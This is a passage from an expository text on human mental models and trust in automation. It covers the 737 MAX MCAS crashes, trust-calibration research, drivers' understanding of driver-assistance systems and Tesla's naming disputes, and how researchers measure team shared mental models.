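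Boeing added MCAS so that the MAX would handle like the previous generation of 737s. According to Barshi, Degani and colleagues, in *Analyses of the Boeing 737MAX Accidents*, MCAS pushed the nose down by moving the *stabilizer*, the small horizontal wing at the tail. It could do this only when the flaps on the main wings were up, and it depended on a single sensor that measured the angle at which the air met the wing. *Final Report B38M (PK-LQP) en route northeast of Jakarta Indonesia* (2019), by Indonesia's transport safety investigators (KNKT), found that a fault in this sensor made MCAS repeatedly force the nose down on the Lion Air flight.

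If the 737's autopilot failed and moved the stabilizer to push the nose down, the pilot could stop the stabilizer motor by pulling back on the control column. Boeing disabled this cut-off whenever MCAS was active, because MCAS was meant to operate while the pilot was pulling back. Barshi and colleagues use a small diagram of the machine's logic to show that a pilot who did not know which system was moving the stabilizer could not predict whether pulling back would stop it. The behaviour would have seemed random to the pilot, although a designer could predict it entirely. In Degani and Heymann's terms, the pilot's model included a change that the machine would not make.

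*Lion Air Flight 610*, an online summary of the accident, reports the investigators' finding that Boeing had assumed pilots would immediately recognise the problem and override it with the manual controls. Doing so was supposed to "not require exceptional piloting skill or strength". Near the end of the flight, the first officer pulled on the column with 103 pounds of force. The full investigation, KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), has separate sections on how quickly Boeing assumed a crew would recognise and respond to the fault, and on how it assessed the crew's workload.

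So guarding against a failed sensor was mainly the crew's job, the kind of leftover task Bainbridge had described. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) takes her argument further. Engineers tend to treat differences in how people perform as a weakness to eliminate, although their procedures and automatic systems would not work without people's ability to adapt.

The same sensor fault also made the problem much harder to recognise. As the Lion Air jet left the ground, the captain's control column began shaking continuously to warn of a stall, in which the wings lose their lift. Alerts then warned that the captain's and first officer's instruments showed different speeds and altitudes. The captain asked the first officer to carry out the emergency steps for unreliable airspeed, but got no response. When the captain asked for the written checklist, the first officer had trouble finding it.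 Barshi and colleagues interpret this as a sign of severe stress.

MCAS became active only when the pilots raised the flaps, as they would on a normal flight. The captain briefly had the flaps lowered again, which stopped it, and Barshi and colleagues conclude that the flight could have landed safely if the flaps had stayed down. But the flaps went up again, and there is no discussion of this in the published transcript. Over the following minutes MCAS pushed the nose down 21 times, and each time the captain brought it back up with a thumb switch that moves the stabilizer. The captain did not tell the first officer about this before handing over control. The first officer used the switch too little, and the aircraft dived into the sea.

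Knowing about MCAS could have helped, because a pilot who knew that it worked only with the flaps up would have had a reason to leave them down. Kieras found this sort of knowledge useful on the control panel because a person can infer from it what to do. The Jakarta Post's *Boeing jet design flaw led to Lion Air JT610 crash* (2019) reports that investigators cited the lack of information about how to handle such a failure as one cause of the crash.

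Two other flights suggest that knowing about MCAS was neither necessary nor sufficient. The Lion Air aircraft had a similar problem on its previous flight, with a different crew. They used the standard checklist for a runaway stabilizer and landed in Jakarta, presumably without having heard of MCAS. Their functional model was good enough because they knew how to stop the stabilizer, even without knowing what was moving it. But they did not record in the aircraft's log that the control column had shaken or that they had used the checklist, so neither the mechanics nor the next crew learned what had happened. The Ethiopian pilots flew after Boeing had told airlines about MCAS. Barshi and colleagues write that they "supposedly knew about MCAS" and had reviewed how to disable it, yet they also lost control. Three flights are too few to separate the effects of knowledge from those of skill, stress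 and luck, and the crews faced somewhat different conditions.

The Indonesian investigators also found more than one cause. *Lion Air Flight 610* (Molloy, 2019) describes their conclusion that Boeing's design began the chain of events, but that the crash would not have happened without other factors. They listed nine. One, as reproduced by the Bureau of Aircraft Accidents Archives, was the crew's failure to manage the many alerts, the repeated MCAS activations and the conversations with air traffic control. The investigators attributed this to the difficulty of the situation and to weaknesses in flying and communication that had already appeared in the pilots' training.

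The design of MCAS made the pilots' lack of knowledge about it matter more. If MCAS had required two sensors to agree, a fault in one would not have activated it, and the pilots' ignorance of it would have done no harm on that flight. Barshi and colleagues propose that designers compare the machine with the pilot's likely model before an aircraft enters service, then remove any conflict or make it visible through displays, alerts or training. They made their comparison after the crashes, when they already knew where to look. Rushby's search found two further problems in a proposed repair without that advance knowledge, though in a far simpler system.

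## Trust in automation, from process plants to cars

Many automatic systems, unlike MCAS on the 737 MAX, let people choose between using them and doing the job by hand. People get this choice wrong in both directions. When an automated navigation system malfunctioned on the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, the crew did not step in, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. But in some paper mills, operators rejected automatic controllers that could have helped them. *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) discusses both cases in a review of how trust affects people's use of machines. Like earlier research, it calls inappropriate reliance *misuse* and the rejection of a capable system *disuse*.

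### From mental model to trust to reliance

Lee and See distinguish trust from belief and reliance using a framework from the psychologists Icek Ajzen and Martin Fishbein. In this framework, beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow.

Suppose a driver's mental model includes the belief that her cruise control slows down for the car in front, so she trusts it and intends to use it on the motorway. But traffic is so heavy that she never finds a good moment to set it up, and she drives the whole way herself. A researcher who had only a record of her driving might wrongly conclude that she distrusted the system. To avoid such mistakes, researchers can test a person's mental model by asking what the system will do in particular situations, measure trust with ratings, and measure reliance by recording when the person switches the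 system on.

Trust in a machine can rest on beliefs about its *performance* (what it does and how reliably), its *process* (how it works) or its *purpose* (why its designers built it). A functional model covers performance and a structural model covers process. Someone new to a machine has seen little of its performance but may have read what it is for, so trust can begin with purpose. Lee and See argue that trust tends to be fragile when it rests on only one of the three.

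### Trust in a simulated plant

In 1987 Bonnie Muir proposed that trust in machines develops like trust between people. John Rempel and colleagues, who studied close relationships, had argued that people first trust a partner because the partner's actions are predictable. Later they judge the partner to be a dependable person, and eventually they have faith in how the partner will behave in new situations. Muir expected operators to go through the same stages with an unfamiliar machine.

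Muir and Moray (1996), in *Trust in automation. Part II. Experimental studies of trust and human intervention*, tested the proposal with a computer simulation of a plant that pasteurises milk. Such a plant has to heat the milk enough to kill bacteria without spoiling it, so the flow of milk has to suit the heat available. Operators could control the pump themselves or leave it to an automatic controller. The pumps differed in how well they and their displays worked, and the operators rated their trust after each session.

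Operators' trust ratings depended mainly on how competent the automation seemed, and any sign of incompetence lowered them. Operators used the automation when they trusted it and worked by hand when they did not. Muir and Moray also found that the more operators trusted the automation, the less they monitored it. Less monitoring frees operators for other work but gives them fewer chances to notice that they have come to trust the automation too much.

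Muir's stages appeared in reverse order. Faith best predicted overall trust at first, then dependability, and finally predictability. Lee and See suggest this happened because the operators had read a description of the automation's purpose before they saw it work. However, the order may not be reliable. Jieun Lee (2020), in *A Study on Human Trust in Machine under Supervisory Control*, rebuilt the plant and repeated the experiment with 12 male students, then ran it again with engineering students. Dependability was generally the best predictor of trust throughout. Long, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Does automation trust evolve from a leap of faith?*, therefore called for more replications.

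### How trust falls and recovers

John Lee and Neville Moray used a similar plant to study how faults affect trust. Trust fell after a fault, then recovered gradually if the fault was temporary. If the fault was permanent, trust kept falling until operators understood the fault and learned to work around it. Trust did not always return to its old level, even after the automation improved. Lee and See suggest this is partly because an operator controlling a pump by hand cannot see whether the automatic controller would now do better.

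Lee and Moray described these changes with an equation. In a much simplified form, it is:

trust now = a × (trust a moment ago) + b × (performance now) − c × (size of any fault now)

The value of *a* determines how long a fault affects trust. Suppose that *a* is 0.5 and that trust normally settles at 8 out of 10. If a fault lowers trust to 4, half the remaining gap closes at each step, so trust rises to 6, then 7, then 7.5. Raeth and Reising (1998) adapted the equation for combat pilots in a US Air Force report, *Building the LEM2\*R3 Model of Pilot Trust and Dynamic Workload Allocation*. They report that adding values from further back did not improve the full equation's fit to the data. Lee and See report that this kind of analysis accounted for 60% to 86% of the variation in operators' reliance on the automation.

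In the plant experiments, a small fault with unpredictable results could lower trust more than a large but constant error. If a pump always delivers 5 litres a minute less than requested, an operator who knows this can request 5 litres more. Victor Riley similarly found that people relied on faulty automation if they knew about the fault beforehand. So a more accurate mental model can support reliance on a machine, even if the improvement comes from learning about a defect.

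### Self-confidence and the choice of manual control

Lee and Moray found that operators' choice between automatic and manual control also depended on their confidence in their own skill. Operators were more inclined to use manual control when their self-confidence was high and their trust in the automation was low, and more inclined to use the automation when their self-confidence was low. So two operators who both rate their trust at 6 out of 10 may behave differently if one rates their own skill at 8 and the other at 3.

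Self-confidence can be as inaccurate as trust. Lee and Moray (1992), in *Operators' reliance on automation during the control of a semi-automatic process*, disturbed the plant in ways that made it hard to control by hand. Very few operators switched to automatic control, and the rest kept manual control even when this led to a catastrophic failure. When faults made automatic control impossible, however, operators did switch to manual. Liu, Fuld and Wickens gave people an automatic system that copied their behaviour and performed exactly as well as they did, but people still had more confidence in themselves.

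A person's workload also affects how well they supervise a machine. In one experiment that Lee and See describe, people whose only task was to monitor the automation detected almost all its failures, despite Bainbridge's warning that people cannot watch a quiet display for long. People who also had other tasks, even experienced pilots, were worse at detecting failures of highly reliable automation. In a flight simulation, giving people back the job of monitoring the engines for ten minutes substantially improved their detection of later failures. The improvement is hard to attribute to a better mental model, since the break may simply have renewed their attention.

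### Calibration, resolution and specificity

Lee and See use three measures to describe how well a person's trust suits a machine. *Calibration* is the match between trust and what the machine can do. People *overtrust* a machine if their trust exceeds its capabilities and *distrust* it if their trust falls short. *Resolution* is how finely trust follows differences in capability. If a large improvement in the machine only slightly increases trust, resolution is poor. *Specificity* is whether trust attaches to the right part of the machine (functional specificity) and changes at the right time (temporal specificity).

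A hypothetical car can follow a moving vehicle and stop for a parked one, but it is much better at following. The table shows how often each function works and how often three drivers expect it to work. Trust here means the success rate a driver expects, which keeps the arithmetic simple, although real trust is an attitude and not just an estimate.

| | Actual success rate | Ann's trust | Ben's trust | Carla's trust |
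|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following a moving vehicle | 98% | 79% | 95% | 98% |
| Stopping for a parked vehicle | 60% | 79% | 90% | 60% |

Ann's trust lacks functional specificity, meaning that she does not distinguish between the car's functions. Her trust equals the average of their success rates, so she would seem perfectly calibrated if asked about the car as a whole. But in 100 encounters with parked vehicles, she expects the car to fail 21 times, and it will actually fail about 40 times.

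Suppose an update then raises the success rate for parked vehicles to 80%. The average rises from 79% to 89%, and Ann's trust in the car rises by the same amount, so her resolution is good. However, she still trusts the car too much when it has to stop for a parked vehicle and too little when it has to follow.

Before the update, Ben knows which function is weaker, so his trust has some specificity. But its resolution is poor, because the functions' success rates differ by 38 percentage points and he expects a difference of 5. He also expects only ten failures in 100 encounters with parked vehicles. Carla is right about both functions. But if heavy rain reduces the success rate for following to 85% and she still expects 98%, her trust lacks temporal specificity.

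Operators in the plant experiments showed functional specificity, in that a fault in one automatic controller did not lower their trust in similar controllers that worked independently. Lee and See point out that how specific a person's trust becomes depends on what the machine displays and what the person is trying to do. A driver who sees only one "assistance on" light has less information for deciding which parts of the system to trust than an operator with a separate display for each pump.

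### Explaining why a machine makes mistakes

Designers might explain a machine's errors to help people calibrate their trust in it. *The role of trust in automation reliance* (Dzindolet et al., 2003) reports three studies of such explanations with students at Cameron University in Oklahoma. The students viewed slides of terrain at Fort Sill, a nearby army base, and decided whether each one contained a camouflaged soldier, with help from an automated aid. They considered the aid trustworthy at first, but after seeing it make errors, they distrusted even reliable aids.

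Students who had learned why the aid might err trusted and relied on it more. The explanation corrected unjustified distrust, but it also increased trust when trust was unjustified. One possible reason is that an explanation can make errors seem reasonable without showing how common they are. People who learn that a shadow can look like a soldier might excuse the aid's errors, but they would still need to know whether these occur on one slide in 50 or one in three.

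Information about how reliable a system is, or when it tends to fail, may therefore be more useful. In a study that Lee and See describe, pilots used a display that predicted the movements of other aircraft. Knowing that the predictions were not completely reliable helped them calibrate their trust and divide their attention between the predictions and the raw data. Anthony Masalonis found that air traffic controllers trusted a decision aid more appropriately after training on how its reliability varied with the situation. Both kinds of information improve a person's functional model, whereas an explanation of why the system fails improves their structural model.

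### Drivers' models of cruise control

*Adaptive cruise control* keeps a car at the speed the driver has chosen and at a set distance from the vehicle in front. It cannot handle every situation, and many drivers don't know all its limitations. Drivers, unlike pilots, may start using such automation without any training.

Beggiato and Krems (2013), in *The evolution of mental model, trust and acceptance of adaptive cruise control*, examined how much the information drivers first receive about the system matters. They selected 51 people from 396 applicants and divided them into three groups. One read a correct description that covered all the potential failures, another read an incomplete description that omitted them, and the third read an incorrect description. The researchers then tracked the drivers' mental models, trust and acceptance of the system over repeated drives.

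Even the incomplete and incorrect models became more realistic with experience. But the more drivers had to revise their models, the less they trusted and accepted the system, according to Beggiato's dissertation, *Changes in motivational and higher level cognitive processes*. The idealised description raised trust and acceptance only at first, and both declined steadily as drivers met limitations they had not expected. A manufacturer therefore gains little in the long run by leaving problems out of its manual, at least if drivers encounter them.

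That condition matters because drivers, like the airline pilots Sarter and Woods studied, can correct their models only through situations they encounter. A driver might use cruise control for years before discovering a rare limitation in a collision. The dissertation concludes that trial and error without accompanying information is not enough to develop stable trust.

One study suggests that a driver's mental model matters more than trust when the system fails. In *Reaction to a critical situation during driving with Adaptive Cruise Control* (2015), Bianchi Piccinini, Rodrigues and colleagues compared drivers who already used adaptive cruise control with drivers who did not. They found that the users' mental models affected how they reacted to a failure, but found no effect of trust. This makes sense if drivers have to recognise a failure before they can respond to it. But the study had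 only 26 participants, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect of trust.

Newer cars can steer as well as control their speed, but the driver still has to supervise. Jieun Lee studied drivers in a simulator of such a partially automated car. Some drivers had more detailed information about the system than others, and the system failed either because of a limitation or because of a malfunction. The drivers seemed to care more about whether a failure put them in serious danger than about its type. The type is still useful to know, because a limitation will probably cause trouble again in the same conditions, while a malfunction may need a repair.

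Kraus et al. (2019) studied trust in more highly automated cars, which people don't have to watch but must take over when asked. Jieun Lee reports that in this study a request to take over lowered trust only immediately afterwards, and that trust otherwise kept rising as people experienced driving without errors.

### What a name leads drivers to expect

A driver may first learn about a system from its name. According to CleanTechnica's *Autopilot & Full Self Driving* (2022), the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by US insurers, warned in 2019 that names such as "Autopilot" tended to make drivers overestimate what a system could do. Tesla used that name and "Full Self-Driving Capability" for features that required the driver to supervise. Its marketing also described a system designed for trips "with no action required by the person in the driver's seat".

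After five days of hearings in July 2025, a California judge concluded that both names were misleading and broke state law, and proposed suspending Tesla's licences to manufacture and sell cars for 30 days. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) adopted the finding on 16 December, according to California DMV's *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025). It put the manufacturing suspension on permanent hold and gave Tesla 60 days to deal with the name "Autopilot" before it would suspend the sales licence. Tesla had already changed the other name to "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)". California DMV's *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026) explains that Tesla avoided the suspension by dropping "Autopilot" from its California marketing.

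In February 2026, Tesla nevertheless sued to overturn the ruling, arguing that the DMV had never proved that consumers were confused about whether they could safely leave the driving to the car. Electrek, a trade publication highly critical of Tesla on this issue, replies in *Tesla sues California DMV to reverse 'Full Self-Driving' false advertising ruling* that Tesla's own evidence suggested consumers were confused. In a poll that the company presented at the hearing, the names had left about a third of buyers at least partly confused about what the systems could do.

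The poll is evidence about buyers' mental models, but not about their reliance, because it cannot show how closely confused buyers watch the road. A buyer who misunderstands the name might learn better from the manual or from a few drives, as Beggiato and Krems's participants did. In February 2026, a federal judge upheld a $243 million jury verdict against Tesla over a fatal crash involving Autopilot. Electrek also cites this verdict as proof that the marketing misled drivers, but a verdict about one crash cannot show how often a name leads to overtrust, or separate the name's effect from those of the car's design and the driver's experience.

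In October 2026 Tesla also dropped the name "Full Self-Driving" in Europe to help win approval for the system there, according to Claims Journal's *Tesla Drops 'Self-Driving' Branding to Appease Europe Regulators* (2026). Lambert's *Tesla drops 'Full Self-Driving' name in Europe after Germany pushback* (2026) reports that Tesla renamed the system "Tesla Assisted Driving" there after Germany called the old name misleading, but kept the old name in the United States. Differences in roads, rules and earlier publicity would make it hard to isolate the name's effect by comparing European and American drivers. A better experiment would give similar drivers the same car but vary the system's name, then measure what they expect the system to do, how much they trust it and how often they look away from the road.

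## What team members share and how it is measured, from the 1990s

On the Lion Air flight, the captain handed over control without telling the first officer about the thumb switch that had been keeping the nose up. Each pilot needed to understand the aircraft, but the captain also needed to realise what the first officer didn't know. Around 1990, Janis Cannon-Bowers and Eduardo Salas, psychologists who studied training for the US Navy, became interested in expert military teams whose members were very good at recognising what their teammates didn't know. These teams coordinated smoothly under pressure, with little discussion of who should do what.

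### Helping without being asked

Several experiments had found similar behaviour. Stout, Cannon-Bowers and Salas, in *The Role of Shared Mental Models in Developing Team Situational Awareness*, describe a simulation in which pairs had to destroy enemy threats with limited resources. When the workload was high, players passed resources to their partners in time without being asked and without an agreed plan. Serfaty and Kleinman (1990), in *Adaption processes in team decisionmaking and coordination*, proposed that teams generally coordinate explicitly, by responding to requests, when they have time to spare, and shift to implicit coordination as the workload grows.

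Judith Orasanu reanalysed transcripts of ten two-person airline crews in a flight simulator and found that effective and ineffective crews communicated about equally often. But the captains of effective crews made more plans and spent less time reacting to events. Orasanu thought the captains' talk gave both pilots the same understanding of the problem, so each could contribute to solving it.

In *Shared mental models in expert team decision making*, Cannon-Bowers, Salas and Converse (1993) explained implicit coordination with the idea of a *team mental model*, the overlapping knowledge that members hold about their task, equipment and each other. (They and many later authors call it a "shared mental model".) Someone who understands a teammate's job can predict what the teammate will need and provide it before being asked. Craik described the same use of a mental model, but for predicting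 the behaviour of a bridge instead of a colleague.

The best early evidence was indirect. In 1952, Hemphill and Rush gave B-29 bomber crews a multiple-choice exam on their crewmates' duties. Crews that scored higher were also rated as performing better. But able or experienced people might do well on both, whether or not knowing each other's duties helped them. To find out, researchers would have to measure what knowledge team members shared, and to do that they first had to decide what the knowledge was about.

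### Four kinds of knowledge

Cannon-Bowers and colleagues divided the knowledge into four kinds. Stout and colleagues give the example of a fighter aircraft with a pilot and a flight officer who operates the radar. The pilot doesn't need to know in detail how the radar works, but should know when the radar screen lacks information the officer needs, and supply it. The last column of the table extends this example.

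| Kind of knowledge | What it covers | What both crew members might know |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment | The tools and technology the team uses | The radar screen does not always show all the flight information |
| Task | Procedures, strategies and conditions | The steps for intercepting another aircraft, and how bad weather changes them |
| Team interaction | Responsibilities, and who tells whom what | The pilot reads out the missing information before the officer has to ask |
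| Teammates | Each person's skills, habits and weaknesses | This officer is new to the radar and goes quiet when busy |

Researchers have since divided this knowledge in other ways. Mathieu and colleagues, in *The influence of shared mental models on team process and performance* (2000), combined equipment and task into a taskwork model, and interaction and teammates into a teamwork model. Van Rensburg, Santos and colleagues, in *The Five-Factor Perceived Shared Mental Model Scale* (2022), object to combining interaction and teammates, because knowing how to communicate with teammates is different from knowing which of them is the expert on a subject. They keep the four kinds separate and add a fifth, about time, because members also need to agree on when the work has to happen.

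All this knowledge is fairly lasting. A team also needs a temporary picture of what is happening now, which Cooke, Salas and colleagues (2000) call a *team situation model* in *Measuring Team Knowledge*. The distinction matches the one Gentner drew between a person's lasting and temporary models. In December 1972, the crew of Eastern Airlines flight 401 became so preoccupied with a faulty landing-gear light that they didn't notice the autopilot had disengaged, and the aircraft crashed into the Florida Everglades. They presumably knew how an autopilot works, so a questionnaire about autopilots given the day before would not have revealed the problem.

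### What "shared" means

Sharing can mean holding the same thing, as with a belief, or dividing something up, as with a dessert. In *Team Mental Model: Construct or Metaphor?* (1994), Richard Klimoski and Susan Mohammed asked which sense applied to teams. Members' models could be identical, overlap in part, or contain different knowledge that fits together.

Identical mental models would defeat the purpose of having a team. A surgeon and a nurse need some knowledge in common, but the nurse doesn't need to know everything the surgeon knows, and probably couldn't learn it while doing another job. Cooke and colleagues quote Klimoski and Mohammed as saying that completely overlapping models are "dysfunctional with regard to team performance". Cannon-Bowers and colleagues suspected that too much overlap could lead to *groupthink*, in which members stop questioning a shared view. Stout and colleagues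 went further and said that compatible knowledge, rather than overlap, was critical, because it lets teammates correctly interpret and predict each other's actions.

In one study that Cooke and colleagues describe, people with the same role on different teams had more similar mental models than people with different roles on the same team. This supports the idea that knowledge is divided among team members.

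Klimoski and Mohammed also argued that a team's knowledge is more than the sum of what its members know. Cooke and colleagues illustrate this with a pilot who knows of a threat at point A and a co-pilot who knows of one at point B. If the co-pilot is too intimidated to speak, the crew may fly to B. If the two talk, they may work out that there is probably another threat at C, which neither knew about. But most researchers have measured each member's knowledge separately and combined the results, which leaves out whatever the members would have worked out together.

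### Choosing concepts and rating pairs

The most common method starts with a list of concepts that matter to the team's work. In *Team mental models and team performance*, Lim and Klein (2006) studied 71 combat teams in the Singapore Armed Forces. They asked five experienced soldiers what makes such a team effective, and from the answers chose 14 statements about taskwork and 14 about teamwork, such as "Team members are cross-trained to carry out other members' tasks" and "Team members trust each other."

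Each team member then rates how closely every pair of concepts is related, usually from 1 (unrelated) to 7 (highly related). With n concepts, the number of pairs is:

n × (n − 1) / 2

The number of pairs grows quickly as concepts are added, from six pairs for four concepts to 91 for 14. Lim and Klein's soldiers rated every pair in two lists of 14 concepts, so each soldier made 182 ratings.

Suppose an expert, a pilot and a flight officer rate four concepts used in planning a flight. The expert knows that the route has to avoid enemy defences, that its length determines how much fuel the aircraft burns, and that the remaining fuel affects the aircraft's landing weight. The pilot and flight officer have badly misunderstood all of this in exactly the same way.

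| Pair of concepts | Expert | Pilot | Flight officer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Route and fuel | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| Route and enemy defences | 6 | 2 | 2 |
| Enemy defences and fuel | 2 | 6 | 6 |
| Enemy defences and landing weight | 1 | 7 | 7 |
| Route and landing weight | 2 | 6 | 6 |
| Fuel and landing weight | 5 | 3 | 3 |

### Comparing the ratings

*Matrix correlation* compares two people's ratings pair by pair. It is 1 if their ratings rise and fall together perfectly, 0 if there is no such relationship, and −1 if one person's ratings fall exactly as the other's rise. The pilot and the flight officer gave the same ratings, so their similarity is 1. But each of their ratings equals 8 minus the expert's, so both have an accuracy of −1, the lowest possible, and the crew's average accuracy is also −1.

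*Pathfinder* is a computer method that turns each person's ratings into a network and keeps only the most important links. It treats closely related concepts as near each other. In this example, subtracting a rating from 8 gives a distance, so the expert's rating of 7 for route and fuel becomes a distance of 1. Pathfinder then removes a direct link if there is a shorter way round through other concepts. For the expert, the direct distance between enemy defences and fuel is 6. Going through the route takes 2 + 1 = 3, so the direct link disappears. Repeating this for every pair leaves three links in each network:

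```
Expert:        enemy defences --- route --- fuel --- landing weight

Pilot and
flight         fuel --- enemy defences --- landing weight --- route
officer:
```

The similarity of two networks is the share of their links that they have in common:

similarity = links in both networks / links in at least one network

If one network has four links and another has only three of them, their similarity is 3/4, or 0.75. The pilot's and flight officer's networks have the same three links, so their similarity is 3/3 = 1. Neither network shares a link with the expert's, so each has an accuracy of 0/6 = 0.

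The two methods give different figures for accuracy because a Pathfinder score cannot fall below 0. Matrix correlation can distinguish a crew whose ratings are the opposite of the expert's from one whose ratings are unrelated to them, while Pathfinder may give both crews a score of 0. The choice of method seems to matter less with real teams. Lim and Klein scored 74 pairs of soldiers both ways, and the two sets of scores had an average correlation of about 0.88.

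A low similarity score can also arise by chance. Cooke and colleagues give the example of a pilot and a navigator whose networks share two of nine links, a similarity of 0.22. Two random networks would have a 30% chance of matching that closely, so the score is little evidence that the two people think alike.

### From pairs of people to a team

To score a whole team, researchers usually average the similarity of every pair of members. Across the teams Lim and Klein studied, this score averaged only 0.20 after ten weeks together. The average can hide large differences between pairs. In one eight-man team whose scores they published, the average was about 0.27, but one soldier's similarity to his teammates ranged from 0.08 to 0.24, while two of the others had a similarity of 0.53. If a team's success depends on the member least similar to the others, the lowest score may be more informative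 than the average.

To measure how accurate team members' mental models are, researchers need a correct model to compare them with. Lim and Klein used the average of three army captains' ratings as this standard. The similarity between the captains' networks averaged 0.71 for taskwork and 0.59 for teamwork, so they agreed far more than the soldiers did, but not completely. Later researchers have asked whether a team could do equally well with any of several expert models.

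Averages are less suitable when members have different jobs. Cooke and colleagues propose scoring each person on the knowledge their own role requires, and separately on their knowledge of a teammate's role. They also suggest checking for gaps that no member can fill. In their example, a pilot and a navigator take a ten-question test. The pilot gets four right and the navigator six, for an average of 50%. But the navigator's six include the pilot's four, so neither can answer the remaining four. A different crew with the same two scores could have answered all ten between them. The gaps can matter more than the average, for example if nobody on a flight knows how to land.

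### Concept maps and questionnaires

Ratings of relatedness show how closely people think two things are related, but not what they think the relationship is. A pilot who believed that headwinds save fuel might rate wind and fuel as closely related, just as an expert would. Lim and Klein acknowledge that their method does not capture beliefs about causes. This is a serious limitation in a measure of mental models, because people need to know what causes what to predict what a system or teammate will do.

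A *concept map* can capture more of this. Participants arrange given concepts in a diagram, for example to show the order in which each team member should act. In one study that Stout and colleagues describe, teams of three operated a simulated tank platoon, and the researcher counted how many members' maps had the same content. Such maps suit small teams with well-defined tasks, but Lim and Klein thought it would be too demanding to ask members of a larger combat team to describe everyone's ideal actions. *Card sorting*, in which people group cards into piles that make sense to them, is another way to find out how they organise what they know. Researchers can also build a map from what team members say or write, which avoids imposing a list of concepts on them.

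Questionnaires are much quicker. Some ask members to rate how important each concept is, without comparing it to the others. Members may give the same ratings and still disagree about how the concepts fit together. Other questionnaires ask whether members think they have a common understanding. Van Rensburg and colleagues developed a 20-item scale of this kind that any team can complete in a few minutes. They point out that members may believe they agree when they don't. On the other hand, teammates who agree without realising it may not make use of their shared understanding.

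In *Mental Model Metrics and Team Adaptability* (2010), Resick, Murase and colleagues tested whether such methods measure the same thing. They studied 56 teams of four students who governed a city in the computer game *SimCity 4*. Each student rated how related each pair of ten decisions was, ranked the decisions by priority, and rated the importance of each. The table shows how well the resulting team scores agreed.

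| Methods compared | Correlation for similarity | Correlation for accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Pathfinder networks and priority rankings | 0.42 | −0.05 |
| Pathfinder networks and importance ratings | 0.23 | 0.09 |
| Priority rankings and importance ratings | 0.02 | 0.37 |

A team's model could appear well shared or accurate by one method but not by another, even though the concepts were the same. Only the network scores were related to how well teams coped after a simulated earthquake.

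### How the choice of measure changes the result

*Metaphor no more*, a 2010 review of 15 years of research, reported that many more studies were measuring team mental models directly, by a variety of methods. DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus (2010), in *Measuring Shared Team Mental Models*, combined 23 studies to see whether the method affected the results. They looked at how the similarity of members' mental models related to team *process* (what members do together, such as planning, coordinating and backing each other up) and *performance* (how well the team achieves its goals).

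The table gives average correlations, adjusted for measurement error, with the number of studies in brackets. The rows overlap because DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus classified studies both by how they collected people's answers and by how they represented the structure of people's knowledge.

| How the studies measured similarity | Correlation with process | Correlation with performance |
|---|---|---|
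| All methods | 0.22 (17) | 0.33 (19) |
| Ratings of relatedness | 0.27 (6) | 0.23 (9) |
| Pathfinder networks | 0.31 (3) | 0.31 (5) |
| Concept maps or card sorts | 0.17 (3) | 0.31 (6) |
| Questionnaires | −0.05 (5) | 0.39 (6) |
| Any method that ignores structure | 0.05 (9) | 0.32 (9) |

Teams with more similar models tended to perform better whichever method researchers used, but similarity was linked to team process only when the method captured how people organise their knowledge. DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus concluded that shared knowledge predicts performance, but predicts process only if members also organise that knowledge in the same way. This would make sense if people need to see how their tasks fit together before they can anticipate each other's actions.

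The evidence for that conclusion is thin. The figure of 0.31 for Pathfinder and process comes from only three studies, with a total of 116 teams, and DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus warn against detailed comparisons between methods. The five questionnaire studies of process gave very different results, so their average of −0.05 does not mean that each found no relationship. Most teams completed only one kind of measure, so differences between the teams or their tasks could explain some of the differences between methods.

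Resick and colleagues avoided this last problem by using every method with the same teams. They also found that structure matters, but neither their rankings nor their importance ratings predicted performance, which conflicts with the finding that any method will. With only 56 teams, they could have missed a modest relationship.

DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus also left out studies that measured only accuracy. In their analysis, the pilot and flight officer who misunderstood everything about planning a flight would count as having a perfectly shared mental model.

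## Accuracy, similarity and team performance, 2000 to 2026

A crew like the pilot and flight officer in the planning example should coordinate smoothly, but it is less clear that they would complete their mission. Around 2000, researchers began to compare the similarity and accuracy of teammates' mental models with how well the teams performed. Many early tests used students at computer simulators.

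### Students at simulators

In *The influence of shared mental models on team process and performance*, Mathieu and colleagues gave 56 pairs of undergraduates a series of missions in a simulated combat aircraft. Pairs with more similar models of the task or of teamwork went on to work together and perform better. The quality of their teamwork, such as coordination and communication, accounted for the whole link between similarity and performance, so more similar models gave no clear advantage among pairs that worked together equally well. This fits the theory that similar models help because they let people anticipate each other.

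Marks, Zaccaro and Mathieu (2000), in *Performance implications of leader briefings and team-interaction training for team adaptation*, studied 79 teams of three students who operated simulated tank platoons. They varied the teams' briefings and training, and how unfamiliar the environment was. The teams' mental models predicted performance more strongly in novel environments than in routine ones. Halasz and Moran had similarly found that knowing about a calculator's stack helped only with new problems. In a routine situation, a team can presumably repeat practised steps, but in a new one its members have to work out what their teammates will do.

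Marks and colleagues also found that teams with more accurate models performed better. Webber and colleagues tested for the same relationship that year and did not find it.

### Agreeing on a wrong model

Lim and Klein warn that a team that shares mistaken priorities may work together efficiently towards the wrong goals, with little conflict to alert anyone to the problem. Suppose two soldiers guarding a bridge both wrongly expect an attack from the north. They coordinate well without discussion because both watch the north, but neither is ready when the attack comes from the south. If they had disagreed, one might have been watching the south, or they might have argued and sent someone to check.

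Other shared mistakes do less harm. If the soldiers were told to meet at the north end of the bridge afterwards but both remember the south end, they will still find each other. Their mistake matters only if the rest of the platoon is waiting at the north end.

Researchers test whether the value of similarity depends on accuracy with an equation of this form:

performance = a + b × similarity + c × accuracy + d × (similarity × accuracy)

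If *d* is above zero, similarity helps more when the team's model is more accurate. For example, if *b* is −1 and *d* is 4, raising similarity by 0.5 improves performance by 1.1 points in a team with an accuracy of 0.8, but lowers it by 0.3 points in a team with an accuracy of 0.1. If *d* is zero, similarity has the same effect on both teams.

In *Scaling the Quality of Teammates' Mental Models* (2005), Mathieu and colleagues studied 70 undergraduate teams in a flight simulator. Teams performed better when their members' models of the task were more similar. Similar models of teamwork did not help by themselves, but teams did best when those models were both similar and of high quality.

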